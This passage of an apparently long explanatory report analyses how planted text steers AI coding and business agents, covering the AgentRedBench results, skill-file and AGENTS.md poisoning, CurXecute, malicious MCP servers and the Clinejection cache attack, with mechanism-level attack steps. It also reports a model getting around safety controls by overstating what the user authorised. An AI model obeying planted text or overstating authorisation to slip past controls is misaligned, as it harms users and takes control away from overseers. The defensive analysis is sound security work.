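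Security researchers call this kind of change a rug pull. Willison argued in response to the experiment that rug pulls, at least, are preventable. He said the agent's application should show users the tool descriptions when they install a connector and alert them if the descriptions change. Fourteen months later, Microsoft was still warning that in some configurations a changed description takes effect without a new review.

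An alert like this would catch both the random-fact server and the altered tool in Microsoft's finance example, but not a connector that keeps its description and starts returning false responses. Users can limit that risk for a connector on their own machine by staying on a reviewed version, although such a connector is itself a program and may be able to run code without the agent. They can't do this for a connector on the supplier's servers, because the operator can change its responses at any time, including for a single customer or a single hour.

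## Why does an agent act on text from a connected system?

Once an attacker's text is in the context, the attack depends on which tool call the model requests next. An agent has to take some direction from outside text to do its job, and training strengthens the habit. When the training task is to get an old project running, a model tends to succeed only if it uses the setup notes. Tasks like this teach a general tendency to follow competent technical guidance, whatever its source. The forged report in agentjacking exploited that tendency by looking like guidance that usually helps.

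### One label for many authors

A human programmer would also consider who wrote the advice. The model has less information about this, because everything a connector returns gets the same tool-output label, whoever wrote it. One response from a project tracker may contain a manager's decision, a colleague's guess and a stranger's comment. Many connectors return an author's name with each comment, but the name is just more text in the output. The model would have to identify the author's name, determine what that person is allowed to request, and disregard any other name typed into the comment itself.

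In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack in them on an agent's use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". Roughly, this means the agent gives outside text the trust it owes to its principal, the person it works for. Chu sorted the papers alone, and a cause this broad would fit almost any attack by planted text. The term describes the problem well, but it doesn't explain why some planted texts work and others fail.

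Labels can also mislead when they are technically correct. If someone copies a customer's email into the chat, the harness labels the whole message as the user's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on its tests of that model, states that Opus 5.5 did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), an article on a small technology site, locates the weakness in text that users paste in. That would make sense if the model has learned to be wary of tool output in particular, since pasted text isn't labeled as tool output.

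### What the user leaves unsaid

Users rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks an agent to email a summary to "the account owner" hasn't given an address, so the agent looks for one in the customer database. If an attacker can write to the owner's record, the attacker can supply the address.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) calls such gaps underspecified authorisation. It contrasts attacks on these gaps with cruder injections that tell a model to ignore its instructions and follow new ones. Current models often refuse the cruder kind, partly because developers have trained them to put the user's instructions above text from tools. That training helps when the two visibly conflict. But if an attacker writes in the customer record that summaries now go to a different address, the agent sees no conflict and takes the note as a fact about the business. It sends the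 summary there, still trying to do what the user asked.

The attacker has changed what the user appears to have authorised. To catch this, the agent would have to determine whether the person who wrote the note had any right to decide where the summary goes, and often it can't. It could check with the user, but an agent that checked every address, file name and format would save little time.

### AgentRedBench

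Dingeto and Leeney built 215 scenarios around such gaps and published the results in June 2026. They simulated 24 business integrations, including Gmail, Slack, Jira, Salesforce and GitHub, with the same tools the real connectors offer. In each scenario, an innocent user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads while handling it.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the attacker and wrote the planted text to suit the integration and the user's request. Another copy of Haiku judged the result, and if the attack failed, the attacking model used the judge's explanation to write a new version. The attacking model had up to five attempts per scenario.

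In 92 of the scenarios, the attacker only needed the agent to repeat a planted link in its answer, for instance as reading material for a meeting. In the others, the agent had to send something to the wrong recipient or send the attacker's content to the right one. Dingeto and Leeney ran the scenarios against eight models from three companies, with no added defence, and counted partial successes as successes.

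| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano | 63.7% to 72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% to 81.4% |

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant, but about a third of the attacks worked on it. Its true attack success rate on these scenarios may be slightly higher, because in 14 of them the attacking model never produced usable text and the researchers counted the attack as a failure. Excluding those 14, the rate would be about 34 per cent. Across all eight models, 65 per cent of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

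These rates are upper bounds, because the researchers chose scenarios that they already knew could work. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept the 648 (37 per cent) in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded while they were writing the tests. They took the final set from these. The 37 per cent probably understates Haiku's weakness, since many of the rejected scenarios had faults, such as naming tools that didn't exist. The rate for an ordinary business request could be well below the figures in the table, but the study doesn't show how far below.

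Choosing scenarios because Haiku failed them also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the 47-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku to alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves rather than what it can do. But the selection meant Haiku was bound to score badly, and the two models differ in more than their alignment training. Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI and Google models is more convincing, because the researchers didn't select scenarios by how those models behaved. Many of the attacks also worked on other companies' models, even though the researchers chose them for working on Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

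Haiku was both attacker and judge, but this doesn't seem to have raised the scores. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku 92 per cent of the time on whether any harm had occurred. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none. Both researchers work for StackOne, which sells integrations for agents, and their paper also introduces a filter against these attacks, so the results should be read with some caution.

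The harms vary in seriousness, and the easiest one to cause, a planted link in the agent's answer, still requires a person to click it. In a sample of 96 scenarios, with three attempts each against Haiku, attackers planted a link 90 per cent of the time, put their own content into a message 82 per cent of the time, and redirected a message to the wrong recipient 45 per cent of the time. Differences between integrations are harder to interpret. Attacks through GitHub worked in 67 to 100 per cent of scenarios across the six OpenAI and Google models, which puts it among the most exposed integrations, but GitHub had only nine scenarios, so one result changes its rate by 11 points.

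Two other types of attack succeeded no more than 2 per cent of the time against any model. In these, the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description of a ticket, and the attacker tried to get the agent to change its priority or post a comment as well. This is good evidence that gaps in the request matter, although a cleaner test would have repeated the same attacks without the limits. A limit also covers only what the user thinks to mention. In one calendar scenario, the user told the agent not to change events or send email, but that did not rule out including a planted link in the summary.

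### From one integration to another

The researchers wrote 50 more scenarios in which the agent reads planted text in one integration and the attacker wants the agent to change something in another. Against Haiku, 34 of the 50 attacks succeeded (68 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 54 to 80).

Attacks in the sample of 96, also allowed three attempts, had worked on Haiku 77 per cent of the time, with an interval from 69 to 85. The two intervals overlap and the scenarios differ, so it is unclear whether the extra step made the attack less likely to succeed, but it didn't protect the second integration. Restricting who can write to a project tracker achieves little if the agent that updates it also reads a support desk open to anyone.

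This result comes from one small model, and the researchers did not run the chained scenarios on the other seven. Sonnet's much lower rate in the main test suggests it would do better here too, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Evidence on code execution

None of the AgentRedBench attacks ran code. The agents had business tools, and the worst outcome was a message or record that the attacker had influenced. A model that uses an email address without checking it might still refuse a dangerous command, because developers have put a lot of work into making models refuse such commands.

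Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, planted malicious text in the skill files that coding agents load. Explicit instructions never worked on the best-defended agent, but text resembling ordinary documentation led agents to carry out harmful operations in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and model. Plausible guidance therefore works better than crude commands on coding agents as well. Because agents load skill files specifically for guidance, the same text might have less influence in a bug tracker.

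Anthropic's own tests in coding environments produced lower rates. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, and that 7.03 per cent of single attempts on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 may reflect stronger attacks rather than a weaker model, since attackers improve between tests and the Opus 4.8 tests used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the target. A success in these tests means that the agent did what the attacker wanted while working on code, though the attacker's program may not have run.

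These rates are far below the 85 per cent that Tenet reported for agentjacking. Tenet's forgery fitted its targets' task exactly, and an average over many kinds of attack will be lower than the rate for the most effective one. Defenders have more reason to worry about the most effective attack, because a real attacker will use it.

### Current models

Companies have replaced most of the models in AgentRedBench with ones that are more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the study, especially against prompt injection. Haiku 5.5, released in October, is much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

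On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the model at the top of its range, ranked that model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called Opus 5.5 more resistant than Opus 5, a slightly stronger claim than the "similarly or better" in Opus 5.5's system card. All of these statements compare a model with an earlier one, and none gives an attack success rate. The results also don't cover the newer Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

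The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. These are very good results, but 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The browser result is also for Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software, which may include protections that another company's harness lacks.

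The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the constrained coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its graphical interface with no safeguards, 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat, and more often against attacks that came through tools and outside content. A company choosing a model for an agent should therefore look for the failure rate in the setting where the agent will work, rather than the chat rate, which is lower and less relevant.

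A model that resists injection better may not be better at judging who has authorised what. Anthropic found in behavioural tests that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In its summary, Anthropic attributes these cases to attempts to finish the user's task, not to planted text. But AgentRedBench-style attacks depend on this kind of unverified claim, so a model could do very well on injection tests and still have this weakness.

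### Repeated exposure

The Decoder recalls that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If some small rate remains, the total risk depends on how often agents read poisoned items. Suppose that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of acting on each poisoned item it reads, and that a company's agents read 200 of them. Both numbers are invented. If the reads are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

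1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

So a model that acts on one poisoned item in 100 would still give the attacker an 87 per cent chance of at least one success over 200 reads. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the model could act on no more than about one poisoned item in 3,900. Even at 0.05 per cent, the success rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be nearly 10 per cent.

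In practice, however, reads are not independent, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike. In an extreme case, the 1 per cent could be an average over a hundred companies, where one company's agent always complies and the others never do. A company picked at random would then face a 1 per cent risk whether its agent read one poisoned item or 200. If instead ten of the hundred agents complied a tenth of the time and the rest never did, the risk over 200 reads would be about 10 per cent.

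Published tests fall between these extremes and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives them for one and 200 attempts on Opus 4.6. Dingeto and Leeney replayed the same planted text three times against Haiku. The table's prediction assumes that every attempt is independent and as likely to succeed as the first.

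| Test | First attempt | Total attempts | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, same text replayed | 55.2% | 3 | 91% | 68.8% |

In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because scenarios differ. Some attacks work almost every time, so repeating them adds little, and others almost never work however often the attacker tries. Still, persistence raised one attacker's success rate from 4.7 to 63 per cent.

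A lack of independence can also help the attacker. An attacker may write several versions of a text, each suited to tasks where the others would fail. Their successes then overlap less than they would by chance, and the overall chance of success can exceed 87 per cent. An attacker who sees which versions fail can also improve the next one, so that later reads have more than a 1 per cent chance of success. When the attacking model in AgentRedBench rewrote its text after each failure, it succeeded in 77 per cent of the sample, against 69 per cent when it replayed the same text. The interval for that difference runs from −4 to +21 points, so the gain from rewriting may be due to chance.

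An attack success rate measured over many attempts reflects some of this dependence, which readers can't work out from a single-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, the 63 per cent rate after a hundred attempts is therefore a better guide to a determined attacker's chances than the 4.7 per cent rate after one.

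## How does reading turn into running the attacker's code?

When a model follows planted text, the attacker's code runs only if the model's output reaches a program that runs code. A developer's machine has many such programs besides the command line. In some attacks, the attacker has to get the model to request a particular tool call. In others, the connector or the agent's own software runs the attacker's code regardless of what the model does.

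There are four main routes through the model.

| Route | What the model has to do | What then runs the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Ask to run a command | The command line |
| Package | Ask to install a software package | The package's installer, or a program that later loads the package |
| File | Create or change a file | Another program that reads the file and acts on it |
| Flawed tool | Pass some text to a tool | An ordinary programming error in the tool |

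Model requests further down the table look less like running a program, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous commands may still edit a file or pass a name to a tool.

### Commands and packages

In the agentjacking tests, agents followed a recommendation in an error report to run a command. In June 2026, 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, showed that the command can also look like routine setup. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a public code repository made for the demonstration. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message that gives the setup command to run first. When the agent runs that command, a script in the repository fetches a line of text from the internet and executes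 it. This gives the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code, since the attacker's command arrives only while the script is running. But most reviewers would call a script that executes whatever an outside source returns a back door, and the agent could have read the script before running it. A more cautious model might have done so and stopped. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the developer everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. The scripts are easy enough to show, but the downloads are harder because their content can change between the check and the run. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but without a success rate it doesn't show how reliably.

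The package route works because installing software often means running it. Package managers such as npm can run a package's scripts during installation, and the rest of the package runs when a program loads it. But the model treats installing a missing package as a routine step in programming.

In a case from October 2026, Forever Security's monitoring software stopped a corporate customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package, according to the firm's *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The agent was following a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that coding agents look for instruction files in the folder where they start, and that this agent had started in Downloads. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as setting up tools before the user's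 task, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever Security says the file also made the agent rewrite its own configuration, so the attack combined two of the routes in the table.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and content to the Downloads folder without a click, so an attacker could have planted the file this way.

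Forever then ran the attacker's file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and the attack worked from start to finish. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that Codex obeyed in more than 90 per cent of attempts and Claude Code in about half. These are Forever's own figures, and Cornelißen points out that the company sells monitoring for agents. The rates are much higher than most of those for planted text in tool responses. That makes sense, because an instruction file is meant to direct the agent and a comment on a bug report is not.

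The file also stays in the folder, so every session that starts there reads it again and gives the attacker another chance. A Slack message, by contrast, may scroll out of reach after a day. Starting an agent in Downloads doesn't seem rare. VPNLab.io reports that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there on its customers' machines.

The agent's design is part of the problem, although Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Forever Security also notes that operating systems ask for approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet. An agent's harness could do the same for instruction files, or ignore them in folders where a browser saves downloads.

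### CurXecute and the file route

In July 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to run code through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by getting the agent to change a settings file. They called the vulnerability CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. Public channels are usually open to everyone in the workspace, so the attacker needs only ordinary membership. A developer who has connected Cursor to Slack then asks the agent for something that involves the channel, such as a summary of recent messages. The Slack connector returns the attacker's message along with the others. The agent follows the message's instruction to "improve" the file that lists Cursor's connectors, and adds an entry. Cursor detects the new entry and starts the program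 named in it before the user can approve or reject the change.

The agent made a routine text edit and never asked to run a command, but Cursor uses the edited file to start MCP servers. An MCP server on the user's own machine is a program, and each entry in the file names a program and the arguments to start it with. Cursor can't check beforehand whether the program really is an MCP server, because it has to start the program before it can communicate with it. By the time the connection fails, the program has already run. Anyone who can add an entry can therefore run any program on the machine, if the application starts new entries automatically.

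SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* quotes Cursor's advisory, which also says that an attacker could use the file to execute code directly "by adding it as a new MCP server". Other products share the design. OX Security, a vendor that studied many of them, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour intentional and declined to change the protocol, leaving developers to check what goes into the settings. Anthropic has a point, since software that starts local programs has to be told which ones to start. But that makes permission to edit this file as powerful as permission to run commands, and Cursor did not treat it that way before the fix.

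Abu demonstrated the attack with a harmless command that created an empty file, but gives no success rate. The severity scores reflect some disagreement about how hard the attack is. In GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, the record's original publisher scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10, assuming that the attacker needs some privileges and that the attack is complex. The US government's reviewers gave it 9.8, assuming neither. Both scores can be right, depending on the connector. An attacker needs an account to post in a company's Slack but not to email its support desk, and Abu lists support inboxes and issue trackers among the other ways in. Neither score separately accounts for the chance that the model complies.

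Accounts also differ on which version fixed the flaw. Abu and SecurityWeek say 1.3, which BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in Cursor AI Code Editor Enables Remote Code Execution* dates to 29 July 2025. The official record, which GCVE and NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) both reproduce, gives 1.3.9. For a defender, 1.3.9 is the right answer because the official record cites Cursor's advisory and lists every earlier version as affected. "Version 1.3" is probably shorthand for the whole 1.3 series. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* fits this reading, since it gives 1.2.1 as the last affected version and 1.3.9 as the fix, and lists no versions in between.

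After version 1.3.9, another flaw, CVE-2025-59944, still let planted text get past Cursor's protection of the same kind of file. GCVE (2025) published a record of the flaw in October 2025. Cursor fixed it in version 1.7.

Protecting such files one by one is difficult because so many kinds of file can lead to code being run. Build scripts, editor tasks and the files that a command line reads at start-up all contain instructions that some program will run. The delay before the code runs can also be much longer than in CurXecute. If an agent changes a build script on Monday, the code may not run until Thursday, when a colleague builds the project or a build pipeline does so on a shared server. The agent's log would show an edit and no suspicious command.

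### Tools with ordinary flaws

The last route through the model requires the least from it, because the model only has to pass on text it was given. Suppose a carelessly written image conversion tool takes a file name from the agent and inserts it directly into a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter. An attacker can attach an image to a bug report and give it a name that the interpreter will read partly as a command. When the agent is asked to convert the attachments, it passes the name on unchanged, as almost any model would, and the interpreter runs the command.

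Programmers have known about this kind of flaw, called command injection, for decades, and they know how to fix it. Agents make it more dangerous because they pass text from strangers to tools that once received input only from trusted staff. A flaw that seemed minor in such a tool can become serious when anyone can send it input by email.

In June 2026 Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack that chained together three minor vulnerabilities so that an agent's visit to an untrusted website could lead to code execution (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites*). Microsoft has fixed the vulnerabilities. A company that ranks flaws by their individual scores could easily have postponed fixing all three.

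Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, had a flaw that was partly persuasion and partly ordinary error. Its assistant writes components, which are small pieces of a workflow, for the user. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that someone with a low-privileged account could get the assistant to generate or submit component code that ran operating system commands on the server. Langflow scanned such code for dangerous patterns, but *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the scan missed some. This wasn't indirect prompt injection, because the attacker instructed the assistant directly. Planted text might achieve the same if the assistant read it while working for someone else, but neither account describes a test of that.

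A better model is of only limited help in cases like these. It might detect a strange file name or odd behaviour in a component. But if the input looks normal, the model should pass it on, and the tool's programmer has to make that safe.

### Flaws in the connection itself

The Cursor settings file used in CurXecute could also lead to code execution without any decision by the model. SecurityWeek describes a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in which an attacker with write access to a project's code could edit the file directly and put a malicious command in place of an entry the user had already approved, and Cursor gave no warning.

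A flaw in the coding agent OpenCode let a malicious MCP server run code while the developer was signing in. Many remote MCP servers ask users to log in through a browser. The server sends the agent's application the address of the login page, and the application opens it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that on Windows, OpenCode passed this address to a helper that inserted it into a command without sanitizing it. A malicious server could therefore include its own command in the address, and the developer's machine would run it.

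This is command injection again, but now the server supplies the text and OpenCode's own software runs it, without involving the model. The developer has to start the sign-in to trigger the flaw; having the server in the settings or opening a session isn't enough. The attacker also has to control a server that the developer has added, which could be a legitimate server that someone later took over or whose web domain changed hands.

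The same mistake has appeared in several tools. In July 2025 researchers found an almost identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links agents to remote servers. Two months later, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) showed that malicious MCP servers could take over users' computers through sign-in flaws in tools including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that desktop programs are prone to this mistake because they have to open a browser to complete the login, and some software libraries do this unsafely. OpenCode's helper came from one such library. A user had reported the danger in 2023 and the library's maintainers had fixed it in a later version, but OpenCode was still using an older one.

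Pillar Security, which found the flaw, reported it privately on 29 August 2026. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33 but published no security advisory and requested no catalogue number. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports Pillar's warning that this left users unaware of the risk. Automated scanners look for catalogue numbers, so they won't flag the vulnerable versions.

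Anomaly says that servers a user configures are "outside our trust boundary". This is reasonable for a server on the user's own machine, which already runs with the user's permissions and can run code without exploiting a flaw. It is much less convincing for a remote server, because a developer who connects to one agrees to exchange data with it, not to let it run programs on their laptop. Anomaly did fix the flaw, so the dispute is mainly about whether users needed to be told.

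The Langflow flaws reverse the direction of attack, because the attacker acts as an agent connecting to a server. Langflow can be that server, since it can offer its workflows as tools to other agents over MCP. The Hacker News reports that IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin on 28 October 2026 listing four flaws. Two scored 9.8 for severity and required no account. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other allowed code execution through the feature that lists a server's available tools.

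Trent explains that an attacker could obtain an administrator's session in Langflow without a password, then use its workflow-building features to run code on the server. Langflow is designed to run code that its administrators write, so an attacker with administrator access doesn't need another vulnerability. The weakness came partly from an automatic login that was meant for developers' own test machines but was on by default. Langflow servers often hold keys for AI models and credentials for internal systems, so compromising one server can give an attacker access to many other systems.

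Version 1.13.0 fixed all four flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists another serious flaw, published on 3 December, that affects 1.13.0 too and lets a logged-in attacker read or alter data. Version 1.13.1 fixes it. IBM's undated bulletin *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes a separate group of flaws, including one that let a logged-in attacker run commands on the server.

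### Software that arrives malicious

OpenCode and Langflow were legitimate products with flaws. In two other cases, the user installed a program that an attacker had written or altered, and the attacker's code ran as soon as the agent or editor started the program.

On 29 October 2026, developers who installed or updated the Claude Code extension through Cursor's marketplace received a modified copy. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that someone had compromised the marketplace and inserted 66 lines ahead of Anthropic's code. After the editor started, those lines added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine remotely, set themselves to run again later, and sent out details of the machine. The details included the names, but not the values, of stored settings that looked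 like passwords or access tokens.

Cursor says that at most 5,000 users installed the malicious version, which was available for about 11 hours. The attacker could probably log in to far fewer machines, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. But the attacker's code ran on every machine where the extension started, and it could have used its permissions to do other things, such as copying files.

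The case resembles the Amazon Q release of July 2025, except that the code in the Claude Code extension didn't involve the agent. The agent mattered to the attacker only as a popular product that many developers would install and update without checking.

In the second case, the connectors were malicious from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports findings from Apiiro, an application-security company, about servers that posed as tools for checking a trader's reward points on two cryptocurrency exchanges. A user had to copy one from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. When the agent started the server, a hidden task began before the agent called any tool. In a test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched its malware within about 18 seconds of starting.

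One part of the malware stole data. Another monitored the clipboard and, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, replaced it with one of 23 addresses built into the program. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices. This total doesn't measure victims' losses, and Apiiro didn't publish a count of victims.

Invariant Labs' random-fact server, described earlier, worked only if the agent read a changed tool description and acted on it. The fake exchange servers didn't rely on descriptions, because a connector on the user's machine already runs with the user's permissions. Instead, the attackers had to persuade people to install them. Malicious repositories from this campaign came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like mass-produced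 fakes.

### Why better training cannot help with these

An attack goes through the model if it would fail against a model that refuses every request. CurXecute would fail because nothing would edit the settings file. The 0DIN repository and the planted instruction file would fail too. But the modified Claude Code extension would still run when the editor started, and the fake exchange servers would still fetch their malware. The OpenCode flaw would still work during sign-in, and an attacker could still reach a vulnerable Langflow server without involving the victim's agent.

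Training changes what a model outputs, so it can only affect attacks that depend on the output. The earlier formula had four terms for the four links. For an attack that goes around the model, the chance that the model reads the text and the chance that it acts on it both drop out, leaving something closer to:

P(attack) = P(victim connects or installs) × P(code runs)

For a malicious program that works as its author intended, the second term is close to 1, and the first depends on the user, the marketplace and the supplier. For an exposed Langflow server, the first term depends on whether the attacker can reach the server over the network.

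This limits how much a company gains from switching to a more resistant model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it faces a 10 per cent yearly risk of code execution through the model and a separate 5 per cent risk from attacks that bypass the model. If the two are independent, the total risk is about 14.5 per cent. A model that cuts the first risk to 1 per cent brings the total down to about 6 per cent, and a perfect model would still leave 5 per cent. As models improve, the software around them accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

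Approval prompts have the same limitation. The Hacker News notes that a prompt for a later tool call would not have stopped the fake exchange servers, because the malware had already started. For those servers, the important decision was whether to start the connector, which the user made based on a search result and fake stars.

A model can still help if someone involves it in that decision. A developer might ask an agent to find a suitable connector, read its code and install it. The attack would then have to get past the model, and a capable one might notice the hidden task. The model might also be fooled, because an agent that searches GitHub sees the same manipulated rankings as a person. Companies can also use models to look for flaws like OpenCode's before they release a product. This relies on the model's skill at reading code rather than its resistance to planted instructions, and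 it has to happen before the connector runs.

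## What changes when the agent runs on shared build or cloud systems?

An attacker who runs code on a developer's laptop starts with access to one person's files and credentials. Many agents instead run in a build pipeline (CI/CD), which automatically tests, builds and publishes software, or on a cloud platform that hosts agents for a company's staff and customers. The machines there are often temporary and hold few personal files, but running code on one can be far more useful to an attacker because it may share storage or permissions with the system that sends a product to all its users.

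GitHub Actions, the build pipeline that comes with GitHub, can start a job when a programmer submits code, when a stranger opens an issue, or at a scheduled time. An agent in such a job usually runs unattended, so nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. The project's maintainers therefore have to decide which tools the agent may use before they know what strangers will write.

Unattended runs also make the second link easier for the attacker. In agentjacking, Tenet had to wait for a developer to ask about recent errors. When a new issue starts the agent, opening the issue plants the text and makes the agent read it, so P(read) is close to 1. The attacker can choose when this happens and try again immediately. On a public project, outsiders can often see whether each job succeeded, which helps an attacker improve the next attempt.

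### An agent that sorted issues

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, to the project's own pipeline, according to security researcher Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026). Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

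The job inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. This gave a stranger's text more authority than it would have had in a tool response, because the model received it inside the maintainers' instructions and under the same label. Any caution the model had learned toward tool output therefore offered little protection.

Khan tested the weakness in a separate copy of the project. He wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before it continued sorting. Claude installed the package in every attempt, although Khan doesn't say how many he made. The package contained a script that ran during installation, before the model could read it.

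Khan's attack worked every time against Opus 4.5, even though only 4.7 per cent of first attempts against the model succeeded in Gray Swan's test. The issue title's place in the prompt probably helped, as did the request, since coding agents routinely install packages. Khan had also been able to practise. Bargury's investigation of the case, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), lists earlier test issues in Khan's copy with at least three kinds of wording. Anthropic has since released several models that are more resistant, and Khan's result is weak evidence of how often they would comply.

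### From sorting issues to publishing releases

An attacker who got this far would have been running code on a machine with little to steal. The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret the attacker could have reached directly was the key for paid access to Claude. The job had no publishing credentials.

The sorting job did have access to a cache. Build jobs often need the same packages, so GitHub keeps copies that later jobs can load instead of downloading them again. Any job that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the shared cache, even if its own instructions don't include caching. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the product at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded its packages from this cache. An attacker's program in the sorting job could leave altered packages there. Some hours later, the release job would load them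 and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

GitHub guards against this by not letting any job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the sorting job did not have permission to delete one. But on 20 November 2025 GitHub began removing old entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds its size limit, instead of once a day. An attacker can fill the cache with junk, wait a few minutes for GitHub to discard the genuine entries, and put altered ones in their place. Khan says the attack was much harder before this change. Cline added its agent only a month later, so a maintainer who knew the earlier rules could reasonably have thought the cache was safe.

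Willison (2026), in a short post also called *Clinejection*, explains the connection slightly differently, writing that the two jobs stored their packages under the same cache key, the name a job uses to find an entry. That suggests a simple fix, giving each job its own key. Under Khan's explanation, this would not have worked, because a program in the sorting job could write an entry under any key, including the release job's. Khan's explanation is safer to plan around because he has published research on these caches and wrote a tool that automates the attack.

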